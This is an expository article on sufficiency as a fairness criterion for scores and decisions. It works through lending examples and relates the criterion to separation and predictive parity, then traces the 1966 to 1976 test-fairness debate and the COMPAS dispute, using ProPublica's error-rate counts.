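# Sufficiency as a fairness criterion, and the optimal decision rules that satisfy it

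## What sufficiency requires and how it differs from separation and predictive parity

Sufficiency is a statistical fairness criterion for predictions about people, such as the scores used by lenders, employers, universities, hospitals and courts, and for decisions based on them. It requires that among people with the same score, or the same decision, the outcome is equally common whatever their race or sex, so that someone who knows the score learns nothing more about the outcome from group membership. The two main alternatives are independence, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, and separation, which compares how often each kind of error occurs in each group. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan set out all three in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, and argue that the dozens of criteria in the literature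 are essentially variants of these.

### A bank and its applicants

Suppose a bank decides whether to lend to each applicant. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not. The score, S, is a number the bank computes from data such as income and credit history to rank applicants by their estimated chance of repaying. The decision, D, is 1 if the bank grants the loan, or "selects" the applicant, and 0 if it refuses. The protected attribute, A, records which of two groups the applicant belongs to, with A = a for group A and A = b for group B.

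Even "repays" has to be defined. When the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published data on credit scores and race in 2007, it counted people as performing badly if they had fallen 90 days behind on one or more accounts, or had acquired a public record item or a new collection account during the period. Any yes-or-no measure like this ignores differences between defaults in how much money the lender eventually recovers and how long that takes. Sufficiency and separation both take Y as given, so any flaw in Y affects both criteria.

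### Sufficiency of a score

A score satisfies sufficiency if the outcome is independent of the protected attribute once the score is known:

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

With a yes-or-no outcome, sufficiency requires that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) equal P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b) at every score value s that occurs in both groups. Suppose 200 applicants from group A have a score of 620, and 150 of them (75%) repay. If 40 applicants from group B also have a score of 620, then 30 of them should repay. Sufficiency doesn't limit how many people from each group receive a given score, so a score can satisfy it even if group B is concentrated at the bottom of the scale.

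The name comes from the idea that the score already contains whatever the protected attribute could contribute to predicting the outcome. Statisticians speak in much the same way of a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the data can tell about an unknown quantity. (Distributive ethics has an unrelated "sufficiency", the view that justice requires everyone to have enough.)

Sufficiency fixes no particular repayment rate for a score of 620. Calibration does. A score between 0 and 1 is calibrated if a lender can read it as a frequency, so that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay. Group calibration demands this inside every group:

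P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s, for every group a and every score s

A score can be calibrated for the whole population and still violate sufficiency. Suppose 100 applicants from each group have a score of 0.6, and 70 of those in group A repay but only 50 of those in group B. Overall, 120 of the 200 repay, or 60%, so the score is calibrated for the population at this value. But a lender who learns an applicant's group should raise the estimate to 70% for group A or lower it to 50% for group B, so the score violates sufficiency.

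Group calibration implies sufficiency, because if the repayment rate at score s is s in both groups, the two rates are equal. A score that satisfies sufficiency may need relabelling before it is group-calibrated. Suppose the bank sorts applicants into grades 1, 2 and 3, and in both groups 20%, 50% and 90% of the people in these grades repay. The grades satisfy sufficiency but aren't group-calibrated, because they don't equal the repayment rates. Replacing them with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 makes the score group-calibrated.

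*Classification* proves the general case in the same way. For each score value s, let ℓ(s) be the share of people in group A with that score who repay. Because the score satisfies sufficiency, this share is the same in group B. People whose new score ℓ(s) is r may come from several old score values, but each of those values had a repayment rate of r in each group, so the pooled rate is also r in each group. The relabelled score ℓ(S) is therefore group-calibrated, and the bank can apply it without knowing anyone's group.

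Credit scores are a rough real-world example. The Federal Reserve data cover 174,047 people with a commercial credit score, which the Fed rescaled to run from 0 for the least creditworthy to 100. The scores are not probabilities, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan plotted the share of people without a serious delinquency at each score and found that the curves for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian people were fairly close together. They concluded that relabelling the scores without changing their order would make them approximately group-calibrated.

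The term "calibration" has no settled meaning. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, calls a score well-calibrated if the outcome is equally likely in each group at every score value. This is the same condition as sufficiency of the score. Group calibration is slightly stronger because it also requires the outcome rate at each score value to equal the score.

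### Sufficiency of a decision

A decision is a score with only two values, so the same definition applies: P(Y | D, A) = P(Y | D). A decision satisfies sufficiency exactly when the groups have equal positive predictive value (PPV) and equal false omission rate (FOR). PPV is the share of selected people with Y = 1, here the share of borrowers who repay. FOR is the share of rejected people with Y = 1, here the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, state this equivalence for decisions that select some people and reject others; a bank that lends to nobody has no PPV to compare.

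Suppose the bank has 100 applicants from each group and decides as follows.

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, selected | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Group A, rejected | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Group B, selected | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Group B, rejected | 16 | 64 | 80 |

In group A, 40 of the 50 borrowers repay, and in group B, 16 of the 20 do, so the PPV is 0.8 in both. Among the rejected, 10 of 50 would have repaid in group A and 16 of 80 in group B, so the FOR is 0.2 in both. Sufficiency therefore holds. Given that the bank granted a loan, the chance of repayment is 80%, whichever group the borrower belongs to.

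The same counts look much less equal from other angles.

| Rate | Group A | Group B | Criterion that requires it to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.80 | 0.80 | Sufficiency |
| FOR | 0.20 | 0.20 | Sufficiency |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.50 | Separation |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.06 | Separation |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 | Independence |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.32 | None of the three |

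A bank usually makes decisions by applying a threshold to a score, and the decisions may not satisfy sufficiency even if the score does. For now, we take the decisions as given.

### Independence and separation

Independence requires the score or decision to be independent of A. For decisions, this means equal selection rates, a condition also called demographic parity or statistical parity. The bank in the example fails it because it makes 50 loans in one group and 20 in the other. Independence does not depend on the outcome, which can appeal to someone who thinks the groups have an equal claim to credit or who distrusts the repayment data.

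A criterion that ignores the outcome can also be met by selecting carelessly in one group. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Similarly, a bank could lend to the best 50 applicants it can identify in group A and to 50 applicants drawn at random from group B. Selection rates would be equal, but the borrowers from group B would repay at the group's base rate. Only about 16 of the 50 would repay, and in hindsight group B would appear to have wasted its chance. These decisions violate sufficiency because the PPV is 0.8 in group A and 0.32 in group B.

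Separation requires the score or decision to be independent of A given Y. For decisions, this means the groups have equal true positive rates (the share selected among people with Y = 1) and equal false positive rates (the share selected among people with Y = 0). Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced it as "equalized odds" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The loan decisions in the example violate separation. Among people who would repay, 40 of 50 in group A get a loan (80%), compared with 16 of 32 in group B (50%). Among people who would default, 10 of 50 in group A get a loan (20%), compared with 4 of 68 in group B (about 6%).

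Separation and sufficiency use the same four counts per group but divide them by different totals. Separation compares decisions across groups among people who would have the same outcome, while sufficiency compares outcomes across groups among people who received the same decision.

Separation can also hold when sufficiency fails. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, give a hypothetical example of an algorithm that predicts success or failure on parole. Half of 1,000 women succeed, as do a third of 1,500 men. For both sexes, the algorithm misjudges 40% of those who succeed and 40% of those who fail, so separation holds. Yet its predictions of success are right for 300 of 500 women (60%) and only 300 of 700 men (43%). A parole board that knows this has reason to give less weight to predictions of success for men. The male and female figures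 differ only because twice as many men fail. Researchers proved in 2016 and 2017 that, outside degenerate cases, sufficiency and separation cannot both hold when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

Which comparison matters more depends partly on whose perspective one takes. Mitchell and colleagues, in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), associate separation with the people being judged, because it requires that people with the same outcome face the same chances. They associate sufficiency with the decision maker. A loan officer knows applicants' scores when she decides, but not which of them would repay, and one argument they report is that a fairness test should group people by what she knows at that time. The division isn't strict, because a refused applicant also has a stake in the FOR, which measures how often the bank is wrong about the people it refuses.

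Perfect prediction would satisfy both separation and sufficiency. A bank that foresaw every outcome would lend to the 50 people in group A and the 32 in group B who would repay, with a PPV of 1, an FOR of 0 and no errors of either kind. It would still violate independence. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) calls separation and sufficiency "conservative" because both take the existing outcomes as given. If past injustice lowered group B's ability to repay, decisions that reflect that lower ability can still satisfy both criteria.

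### The base-rate identity

PPV, FOR, selection rate and base rate cannot all move freely. In group A, 50 people would repay, of whom the bank selected 40 and rejected 10. Everyone who would repay falls on one side or the other, so the two numbers must add up to the total. In terms of probabilities:

P(Y = 1) = P(D = 1) × P(Y = 1 | D = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y = 1 | D = 0)

or, in words,

base rate = selection rate × PPV + (1 − selection rate) × FOR

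For group A this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and for group B 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The identity holds for any decision, fair or unfair. Benger and Ligett build much of their analysis on it. Similarly, if scores are calibrated within each group, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate.

The identity makes the base rate a weighted average of PPV and FOR, so it has to lie between them. If two groups are to share one PPV and one FOR, both base rates must fit into that interval. The bank in the example has room to spare, since 0.32 and 0.5 both lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rearranging gives the selection rate, provided PPV and FOR differ:

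selection rate = (base rate − FOR) / (PPV − FOR)

Once the bank has chosen a common PPV and FOR, the base rates determine how many loans each group gets. The gap between the selection rates equals the gap between the base rates divided by PPV − FOR. Here that is 18 percentage points divided by 0.6, or 30 points, which is the difference between 50 loans and 20. As long as selected people repay more often than rejected ones and prediction is imperfect, PPV − FOR lies between 0 and 1, so a decision that satisfies sufficiency makes the gap in selection rates larger than the gap in base rates. An applicant from group B might reasonably consider this unfair. The gap in selection rates grows as the decision gets worse at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones.

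### Predictive parity, which is half of it

Predictive parity, in its more common meaning, requires equal PPV but does not constrain the FOR. Chouldechova defines it this way, for people whose score lies above a chosen cutoff. Policing researchers call PPV the hit rate, and machine learning researchers usually call it precision.

Because predictive parity compares only PPV, it can miss large differences between groups. Suppose 48 members of group B would repay, instead of the 32 in the earlier example, and the bank again lends to only 20 members of the group, of whom 16 repay. The PPV is still 0.8 in both groups, so predictive parity holds. But 32 of group B's 80 rejected applicants would have repaid, an FOR of 0.4, twice that of group A. The two groups are almost equally creditworthy, yet group A gets 50 loans and group B gets 20. Full sufficiency rightly fails here because it also requires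 equal FORs.

Predictive parity also depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. If the bank's analysts instead code default as outcome 1 and refusal as decision 1, the PPV becomes the share of refused applicants who would default, which is 1 minus the old FOR. In the modified example, that is 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B, so the same decisions that satisfied predictive parity under the old coding now violate it. Full sufficiency gives the same result under both codings. The coding matters in criminal justice, where Y = 1 normally stands for the bad outcome, reoffending, and being "selected" means being labelled high-risk or detained.

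Authors use different names for these conditions. Benger and Ligett use "predictive parity" for equality of both PPV and FOR, and note that other authors mean PPV alone. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) splits sufficiency into "PPV parity", which it equates with predictive parity, and "FOR parity". *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) also treats predictive parity as a relaxation of sufficiency. Berk and colleagues call the two conditions together "conditional use accuracy equality", because people who use a prediction know the prediction but not yet the outcome. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) gives "predictive value parity" as another name for this combination. Some authors state the conditions as equal false discovery rates (the share of selected people with Y = 0), which is equivalent to equal PPV, and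 equal negative predictive values (the share of rejected people with Y = 0), which is equivalent to equal FOR. Below, predictive parity means equal PPV only, and full sufficiency means equal PPV and equal FOR.

### More than two outcomes

The condition P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S) also applies to outcomes with more than two values. A bank might predict whether each applicant will repay on time, repay late or default. Sufficiency then requires that, among applicants with the same prediction, each outcome occur at the same rate in every group.

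Grazioso and colleagues propose a weaker condition, multi-class predictive parity, which requires only that predictions of each class be correct equally often across groups. With two classes this is equivalent to sufficiency, because the share of correct predictions also determines the share of people who have the other outcome. With three classes it does not guarantee sufficiency. For example, among applicants whom the bank expects to pay on time, 80% might do so in both groups, while the remaining 20% pay late in group A and default in group B. The predictions for that class satisfy the condition, but a lender who knows the group can still predict losses better than one who does not. Protected attributes with many values are easier to handle, because an analyst can treat each combination, say of race and sex, as a separate group, although some groups may be too small to give reliable rates.

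### What a lender can observe

The three criteria require different data to check. Independence requires only the decisions and each person's group. Separation and sufficiency also require outcomes, which may be missing for some people. For example, a bank sees repayment only from people it lends to. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) leaves out independence because checking it doesn't require outcomes.

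In the worked example, the bank has records for the 40 and 10 borrowers in group A and the 16 and 4 in group B, but not for the other four counts, which describe applicants it rejected. It can therefore compute the PPV for each group and check predictive parity. It cannot compute the FOR or the true and false positive rates, because all three depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. In bail decisions, if detention is coded 1, the FOR can be computed from the defendants whom judges release, but the PPV cannot be observed, because a defendant in jail awaiting trial has no opportunity to commit a new crime outside.

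Valdrighi and colleagues prove that checking fairness only among accepted applicants can mislead for three criteria that depend on outcomes. For example, this check can't test for equal true positive rates, because everyone in the sample got a loan and the rate is therefore 100% in each group whatever the bank did. They also point out that a lender can choose applicants so that accepted people in the two groups have similar repayment while the groups as a whole differ. This happened in the modified example, where PPVs were equal but the rejected applicants in the two groups differed greatly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites studies of credit algorithms in which tests on approved applicants systematically misstated both accuracy and fairness for the full pool of applicants.

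One remedy is to predict the missing outcomes, which is called reject inference in consumer credit. The harm from prediction errors depends on the quantity being estimated. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated base rate equals the average prediction error among its rejected members multiplied by its rejection rate. If a model overstates repayment among the rejected by ten points in both groups, the estimated base rate rises by five points in group A, where the bank rejects half the applicants, and by eight in group B, where it rejects four in five. The FOR concerns only rejected people, so its estimate rises by the full ten points. Because the errors are equal, the estimated FORs still match, at 0.3 in both groups. But if the model overstated repayment only in group B, sufficiency would appear violated when it was not, and in other cases the same kind of error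 could hide a real violation. Lenders have little reason to trust these predictions. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) recounts a 2004 study in which Crook and Banasik found that the assumption behind reject inference holds only under narrow conditions.

Another way is to give more weight to past borrowers who most resemble the applicants the bank now rejects. Valdrighi and colleagues use such weights to bound the error of their predictions. The weights become unstable when the bank has rarely accepted such applicants, so a lender using this method benefits from granting some loans mainly for the information they provide. The method can't be used if no one has ever lent to such applicants, because there are no past borrowers to reweight.

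## Fair selection in testing, 1966 to 1976

By 1976 psychologists who studied entrance and employment tests had defined full sufficiency, separation and several related criteria, and some had begun to ask which selection rule is best for the institution that uses the test. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted this work. It barred federally funded universities and larger employers from discriminating by race, and critics soon asked whether the tests these institutions used did so. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) matches the criteria of that decade to those used in machine learning.

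### Regression and the SAT

T. Anne Cleary worked at Educational Testing Service, which administered the SAT, the main US college entrance test. A college can fit a common line to past students' data to predict grade averages from SAT scores. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for members of a group if the line's predictions are consistently too high or too low for them. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.4 for a score of 500, but Black students with that score go on to average 2.6, and the predictions are also too low for them at other scores. The test is then biased against Black students, and Cleary thought bias in this direction might deserve the word "unfair".

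A test is free of this bias if people with the same score have the same average outcome in both groups:

E(Y | S = s, A = a) = E(Y | S = s, A = b)

With a yes-or-no outcome, the average is the share of people with Y = 1, so the condition is the same as sufficiency of the score. With grades, the condition is weaker than sufficiency. Students with a score of 500 may average 2.5 in both groups, even if nearly all grades in one group are close to 2.5 and those in the other range from 1 to 4. Knowing a student's group then still helps predict whether that student will fail. Hutchinson and Mitchell treat the two conditions as equivalent when scores and outcomes follow a bivariate normal distribution, but this also requires the scatter around the regression line to be the same in both groups.

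In 1963, Clark and Plotkin suggested that the SAT might not predict how well Black students would do at interracial colleges. They had followed Black students who sought a scholarship fund's help to enter such colleges. Cleary took up this question, but pointed out that Clark and Plotkin had complete data only for a highly selected part of their sample, and that they had given a grade the same weight whichever college awarded it. She therefore compared Black and white students within the same college, using SAT scores and, where possible, high school class rank.

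Cleary had difficulty finding students to study because some colleges had too few Black students to analyse and most kept no record of race. At one eastern college with about 5,000 male students, two people independently sorted the identification photographs by race, a third settled disagreements, and a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, served as a check. She compared all the Black students there with two samples of white students, one matched on curriculum and class and the other random. A second eastern college had 10,000 full-time students, of whom she identified 148 as Black.

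At the two eastern colleges she found no significant difference between the regression lines. At the third, in the Southwest, the lines differed, and the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. She concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in favour of Black students at that college, and that three colleges were too few to support a general conclusion. The eastern results are weak evidence that the lines were the same, because a real difference can easily go undetected in small samples and any mistakes in sorting photographs would have made the groups look more alike.

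Later studies mostly found the southwestern pattern. Temp (1971), in a follow-up also called *Test Bias*, found that a single equation did not fit both groups at many of the 13 institutions examined. But equations suited to white students predicted grades for Black students that were about the same as, or higher than, the grades they earned. By Cleary's definition, then, the SAT often violated sufficiency, but in the opposite direction from the one critics had expected. Using separate equations does not necessarily solve the problem. Sawyer, in *Using Demographic Information in Predicting College Freshman Grades*, found that equations fitted to each racial or ethnic group were more often than not less accurate on new data than one equation for everybody.

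### Equal chances of success

Robert Guion, who studied hiring, defined unfair discrimination differently in 1966. He wrote that it exists when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. An employer can observe success only after hiring someone, and can never observe a probability of success, so applying the definition requires a statistical model.

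Einhorn and Bass supplied one in 1971. The employer first chooses the lowest chance of success it will accept, say 70%. For each group it then fits a regression line and measures how widely actual outcomes scatter around the predictions, a quantity called the standard error of estimate. If the scatter is normal, a person has a 70% chance of reaching the pass mark when

(predicted outcome − pass mark) / standard error ≈ 0.5

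Suppose an employer sets each group's cutoff at the test score where the predicted performance rating is half a standard error above the pass mark. If the pass mark is 2.0, an applicant needs a predicted rating of 2.2 in a group with a standard error of 0.4, and 2.4 in a group with a standard error of 0.8.

The cutoffs differ, but the employer takes the same risk on the last person selected from each group. In modern terms, the employer converts test scores into group-calibrated chances of success and applies a single threshold to them. No other way of filling the same number of jobs from these scores produces more successful employees on average.

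Cole objected in *Bias in Selection* (1973) that both approaches penalise a group whose outcomes the test predicts less well. Under Cleary's definition, a college uses a separate regression line for each group when the lines differ, and admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades. Poor prediction flattens a group's line, so even its best scorers have predictions close to the group average, and few of them rank near the top of all applicants. The Einhorn and Bass rule adds the second penalty shown above, because it requires a higher prediction when the standard error is larger. Cole thought that uncertainty should, if anything, lower the cutoff. In one of her hypothetical cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and the minority group has lower predictions and a flatter line. About 16% of the minority applicants could succeed, but neither rule selects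 any of them.

Her objection depends on places being scarce. Suppose an employer accepts anyone with at least a 30% chance of success, and half of a group would succeed. If the test is worthless, everyone in that group has an estimated 50% chance, so the employer hires them all. Poor prediction pulls individual estimates towards the group's base rate, which hurts strong candidates and helps weak ones.

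### Fairness to those who could succeed

In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed that institutions select from each group in proportion to the share of its members who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. Cole required that people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group. This means equal true positive rates, which is one of the two conditions for separation.

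The criteria give very different results even when the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. In another of Cole's cases, one regression line fits both groups. Minority applicants score a standard deviation lower on average, and 31% of them would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants. As before, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places.

| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
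|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted outcome, or equal risk | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Selection in proportion to success | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal true positive rates | 16.4% | 20.9% |

Richard Darlington showed in 1971 that such disagreements follow from the definitions. He expressed the definitions as conditions on the correlations r between group A, test score S and outcome Y. Cleary's condition becomes r(A,S) = r(A,Y) / r(S,Y), and Thorndike's becomes r(A,S) = r(A,Y). A third condition, r(A,S) = r(A,Y) × r(S,Y), holds when group and score are uncorrelated once the outcome is controlled for. With normally distributed variables, Cleary's condition corresponds to sufficiency and the third to separation.

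Suppose group and outcome correlate at 0.2, and score and outcome at 0.5. The correlation between group and score must then be 0.4 under Cleary's condition, 0.2 under Thorndike's and 0.1 under the third. The three values coincide only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in outcome. This is an early form of the incompatibility results of 2016 and 2017. The weaker the test, the larger the group difference in scores that Cleary's condition requires. In this example, a test whose scores correlate with outcome at less than 0.2 cannot meet the condition, because the required correlation between group and score would exceed 1.

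Darlington's third condition also makes the verdict "biased in favour of Black students" less secure. Instead of predicting grades from scores, one can predict scores from grades and check whether equally successful students scored equally well. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, note that the same data can then indicate bias against the minority group. In the case in the table, where the regression of outcome on score is identical for both groups, minority applicants who achieve a given outcome scored, on average, three quarters of a standard deviation below majority applicants who achieve the same outcome. Both regressions are valid, but a college using scores to select students cares about predicting grades from scores, while a student who would have succeeded has more reason to care about the reverse.

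### Equal PPV and its converse

Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, introduced equal positive predictive value (PPV) as a criterion but did not advocate it. He credited the idea to Guion and to Einhorn and Bass. Petersen and Novick later pointed out that this was a misattribution. Einhorn and Bass equalise the chance of success across groups for a person exactly at the cutoff, while equal PPV equalises the average chance of success for everyone selected in each group.

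In the table's example, with one cutoff for everyone, every selected applicant has at least a 66% chance of success, which satisfies Einhorn and Bass's criterion. But fewer minority applicants score far above the cutoff, so about 74% of those selected would succeed, compared with 76% of selected majority applicants. To equalise these rates while filling the same 100 places, the college would have to raise the minority cutoff and admit about three minority applicants instead of four or five. Equal PPV is therefore even harder on minority applicants than the rules Cole objected to.

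The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its March 1976 issue to fair selection, with a lead article by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick. They paired each criterion with its converse, the same condition restated for rejection and failure. The converse of Linn's criterion is equal false omission rates, and the two together are full sufficiency for decisions, as Hutchinson and Mitchell observe. Cole's criterion and its converse together give separation.

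They used the converses to argue against the whole family. An institution that selects some applicants rejects the rest, so "fair selection" and "fair rejection" describe the same decisions. Under a sound definition, whether those decisions are fair should not depend on which description one uses.

Thorndike's criterion fails this test. If the college selects 25% and 40% of his two groups, in which 50% and 80% would succeed, the selection rate in each group is half the success rate, so Thorndike would call the procedure fair. But the college rejects 75% of the first group, although only 50% would fail, a ratio of 1.5. It rejects 60% of the second group, although only 20% would fail, a ratio of 3. When the same standard is applied to rejections and failures, the procedure is unfair to the second group.

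Thorndike's criterion and its converse can both hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if every group's selection rate equals its base rate. Let b be a group's base rate and s its selection rate. Thorndike requires s = k × b with the same k in both groups, and the converse requires 1 − s = m × (1 − b) with the same m. If the base rates differ, comparing the two groups gives k = m, and adding the two equations then gives k = 1, so s = b. A college with 100 places for 500 applicants usually cannot make each group's selection rate equal its base rate, and it has no control over whether the base rates are equal. *Definition and measurement of selection bias* (2006) attributes the conflict to the use of ratios, which change when one subtracts both rates from 1, and proposes comparing differences instead. If selection rate minus base rate is the same in both groups, so is rejection rate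 minus failure rate.

The argument is less damaging to Linn's and Cole's criteria. It shows that each is only half of a condition, and the natural fix is to require both halves. With the single cutoff in the table, for example, the PPVs are nearly equal, but about 42% of rejected majority applicants would have succeeded, compared with 29% of rejected minority applicants.

Petersen and Novick rejected that repair too, because both halves hold only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell find a flaw in their reasoning. Petersen and Novick claimed, for example, that equal true positive and true negative rates require equal base rates. The parole example of Berk and colleagues is a counterexample to that claim, and the bank's loan decisions are a counterexample to the corresponding claim about full sufficiency.

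Their worry is still partly justified if an institution may choose only one cutoff per group. With two groups, it must choose two cutoffs that satisfy two equations, so it cannot also choose how many people to admit. In the table's example, the cutoffs that achieve full sufficiency select about 75% of majority applicants and 20% of minority applicants, or about 320 people for 100 places. The minority group faces the higher cutoff.

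### Stating the utilities

If the parity criteria conflict, an institution can drop them and say directly what it values. Petersen proposed this in 1974, as did Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su in 1975, and Petersen and Novick endorsed the approach. In *An Expected Utility Model for "Optimal" Selection*, Petersen (1976) worked out the mathematics for institutions with and without a limit on how many people they can admit.

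The decision maker assigns a utility to each of four outcomes: selecting someone who succeeds, selecting someone who fails, rejecting someone who would have succeeded and rejecting someone who would have failed. The values may differ by group. Each applicant has an estimated chance of success, p. Suppose that selecting a person who fails costs F and rejecting a person who would have succeeded costs R, with no cost for correct decisions. Selecting the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and rejecting has one of p × R, so selection pays when

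p > F / (F + R)

The right-hand side is the cost threshold, c. If the two errors are equally bad, c is 0.5. If the college counts rejecting a promising minority applicant as twice as bad as the other error, c falls to one third for that group. When places are limited, the college admits applicants in order of expected gain.

In *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, Su (1976) argued that the older models also contain utilities, but only implicitly. The rules based on Cleary's definition and on Einhorn and Bass treat an error as equally serious in both groups. Thorndike's and Cole's place more weight on the group with the lower average and the poorer prediction. In the case in the table, the college following Cole's criterion admits minority applicants with a 50% chance of success while rejecting majority applicants with a 67% chance. A college might defend that choice,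 but it should make it knowingly. Su's main complaint was that the implicit weights change with the data, so a college that follows a fixed parity rule may act on values it doesn't hold.

Darlington had similarly proposed in 1971 that institutions decide how many points on the outcome scale selecting a minority applicant is worth, and then select accordingly. Cole worried that such a bonus could lead people to overlook how likely the selected applicants were to fail.

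Utilities determine what an institution should do once it knows its values, but not whose values should count. Su conceded that a minority applicant might call a given set of utilities fair while a majority applicant called it unfair, and that no universally fair procedure can therefore exist. The approach also doesn't establish which of the permitted rules serves an institution best when a law or policy requires parity.

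### Why the work faded

Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on formal definitions of fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately after the 1976 issue. The field had many criteria, proofs that they conflicted, and no agreed way to choose among them. Several leading figures had concluded that the choice was a matter of values. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt tied the competing definitions to ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation, and conceded that the two of them could not agree on a definition. In 2001, Cole called the results of the effort disappointing and added that the profession's views of fairness often differed from the public's.

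Cleary's definition remained in use after the debate. Borsboom and colleagues found it in the 1999 professional standards for educational testing and the 2003 standards for personnel selection. In 1981 the US federal employment service began adjusting scores by group, reporting each applicant's score as a percentile within the applicant's own ethnic group. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

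Test makers, meanwhile, turned from selection to individual questions. In 1979, Janice Scheuneman defined an unbiased question as one that people of equal ability are equally likely to answer correctly, whatever their group. Bias in this sense was easier to study than college grades or job performance, which depend on many things a test maker can't control. But the usual measure of ability was the total score on the same test, so the method would not detect a disadvantage that was the same on every question.

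## The COMPAS dispute and the incompatibility proofs, 2016 to 2017

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that many US courts use, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, and a group of criminologists soon replied that the same data showed no such bias. The two sides were testing different fairness criteria. By early 2017 three research teams had proved that no imperfect score can satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates, a conflict Darlington had already found for correlations in 1971.

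### What ProPublica measured

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. ProPublica reported that its scores are based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records, and that Northpointe did not disclose how it calculates the scores. The company, now called equivant, later objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk model. The recidivism score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

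ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted a person as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The outcome therefore measures arrests, which are only a proxy for crime.

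Here Y = 1 means reoffending and D = 1 means a "higher-risk" label, which ProPublica gave to anyone with a medium or high score. ProPublica chose this cutoff because Northpointe's guide said supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 minus the true positive rate. The counts for the 6,150 Black and white defendants with two years of records were as follows.

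| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |
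| False omission rate (FOR) | 35.0% | 28.8% |

ProPublica stressed the two error rates, which differed so much by race that COMPAS falls far short of separation. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low risk.

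### The reply from predictive values

Northpointe's researchers answered in July 2016 that the proper test was predictive parity. Chouldechova reports that they showed COMPAS satisfies it at the cutoffs that matter. ProPublica's counts are roughly consistent with this: 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants labeled higher-risk reoffended. The false omission rates match less closely, at 35% for Black defendants and 29% for white defendants. Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often under both labels, so if anything the labels understated their risk of arrest. The SAT studies had mostly found errors in the same direction.

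Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a second reply, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016. They complained that ProPublica had ignored the professional standards for test bias, which descend from Cleary's definition, and they applied those standards to 5,278 of the same defendants. In a regression that also included age and sex, each extra point of the score multiplied the odds of rearrest by 1.30. When they added race to the model, it multiplied the odds by only 1.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and the slope of the score was the same for both groups. The score also ranked people about equally well within each group. The chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender was 69% for white defendants and 70% for Black defendants.

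| Risk label | White defendants who reoffended | Black defendants who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

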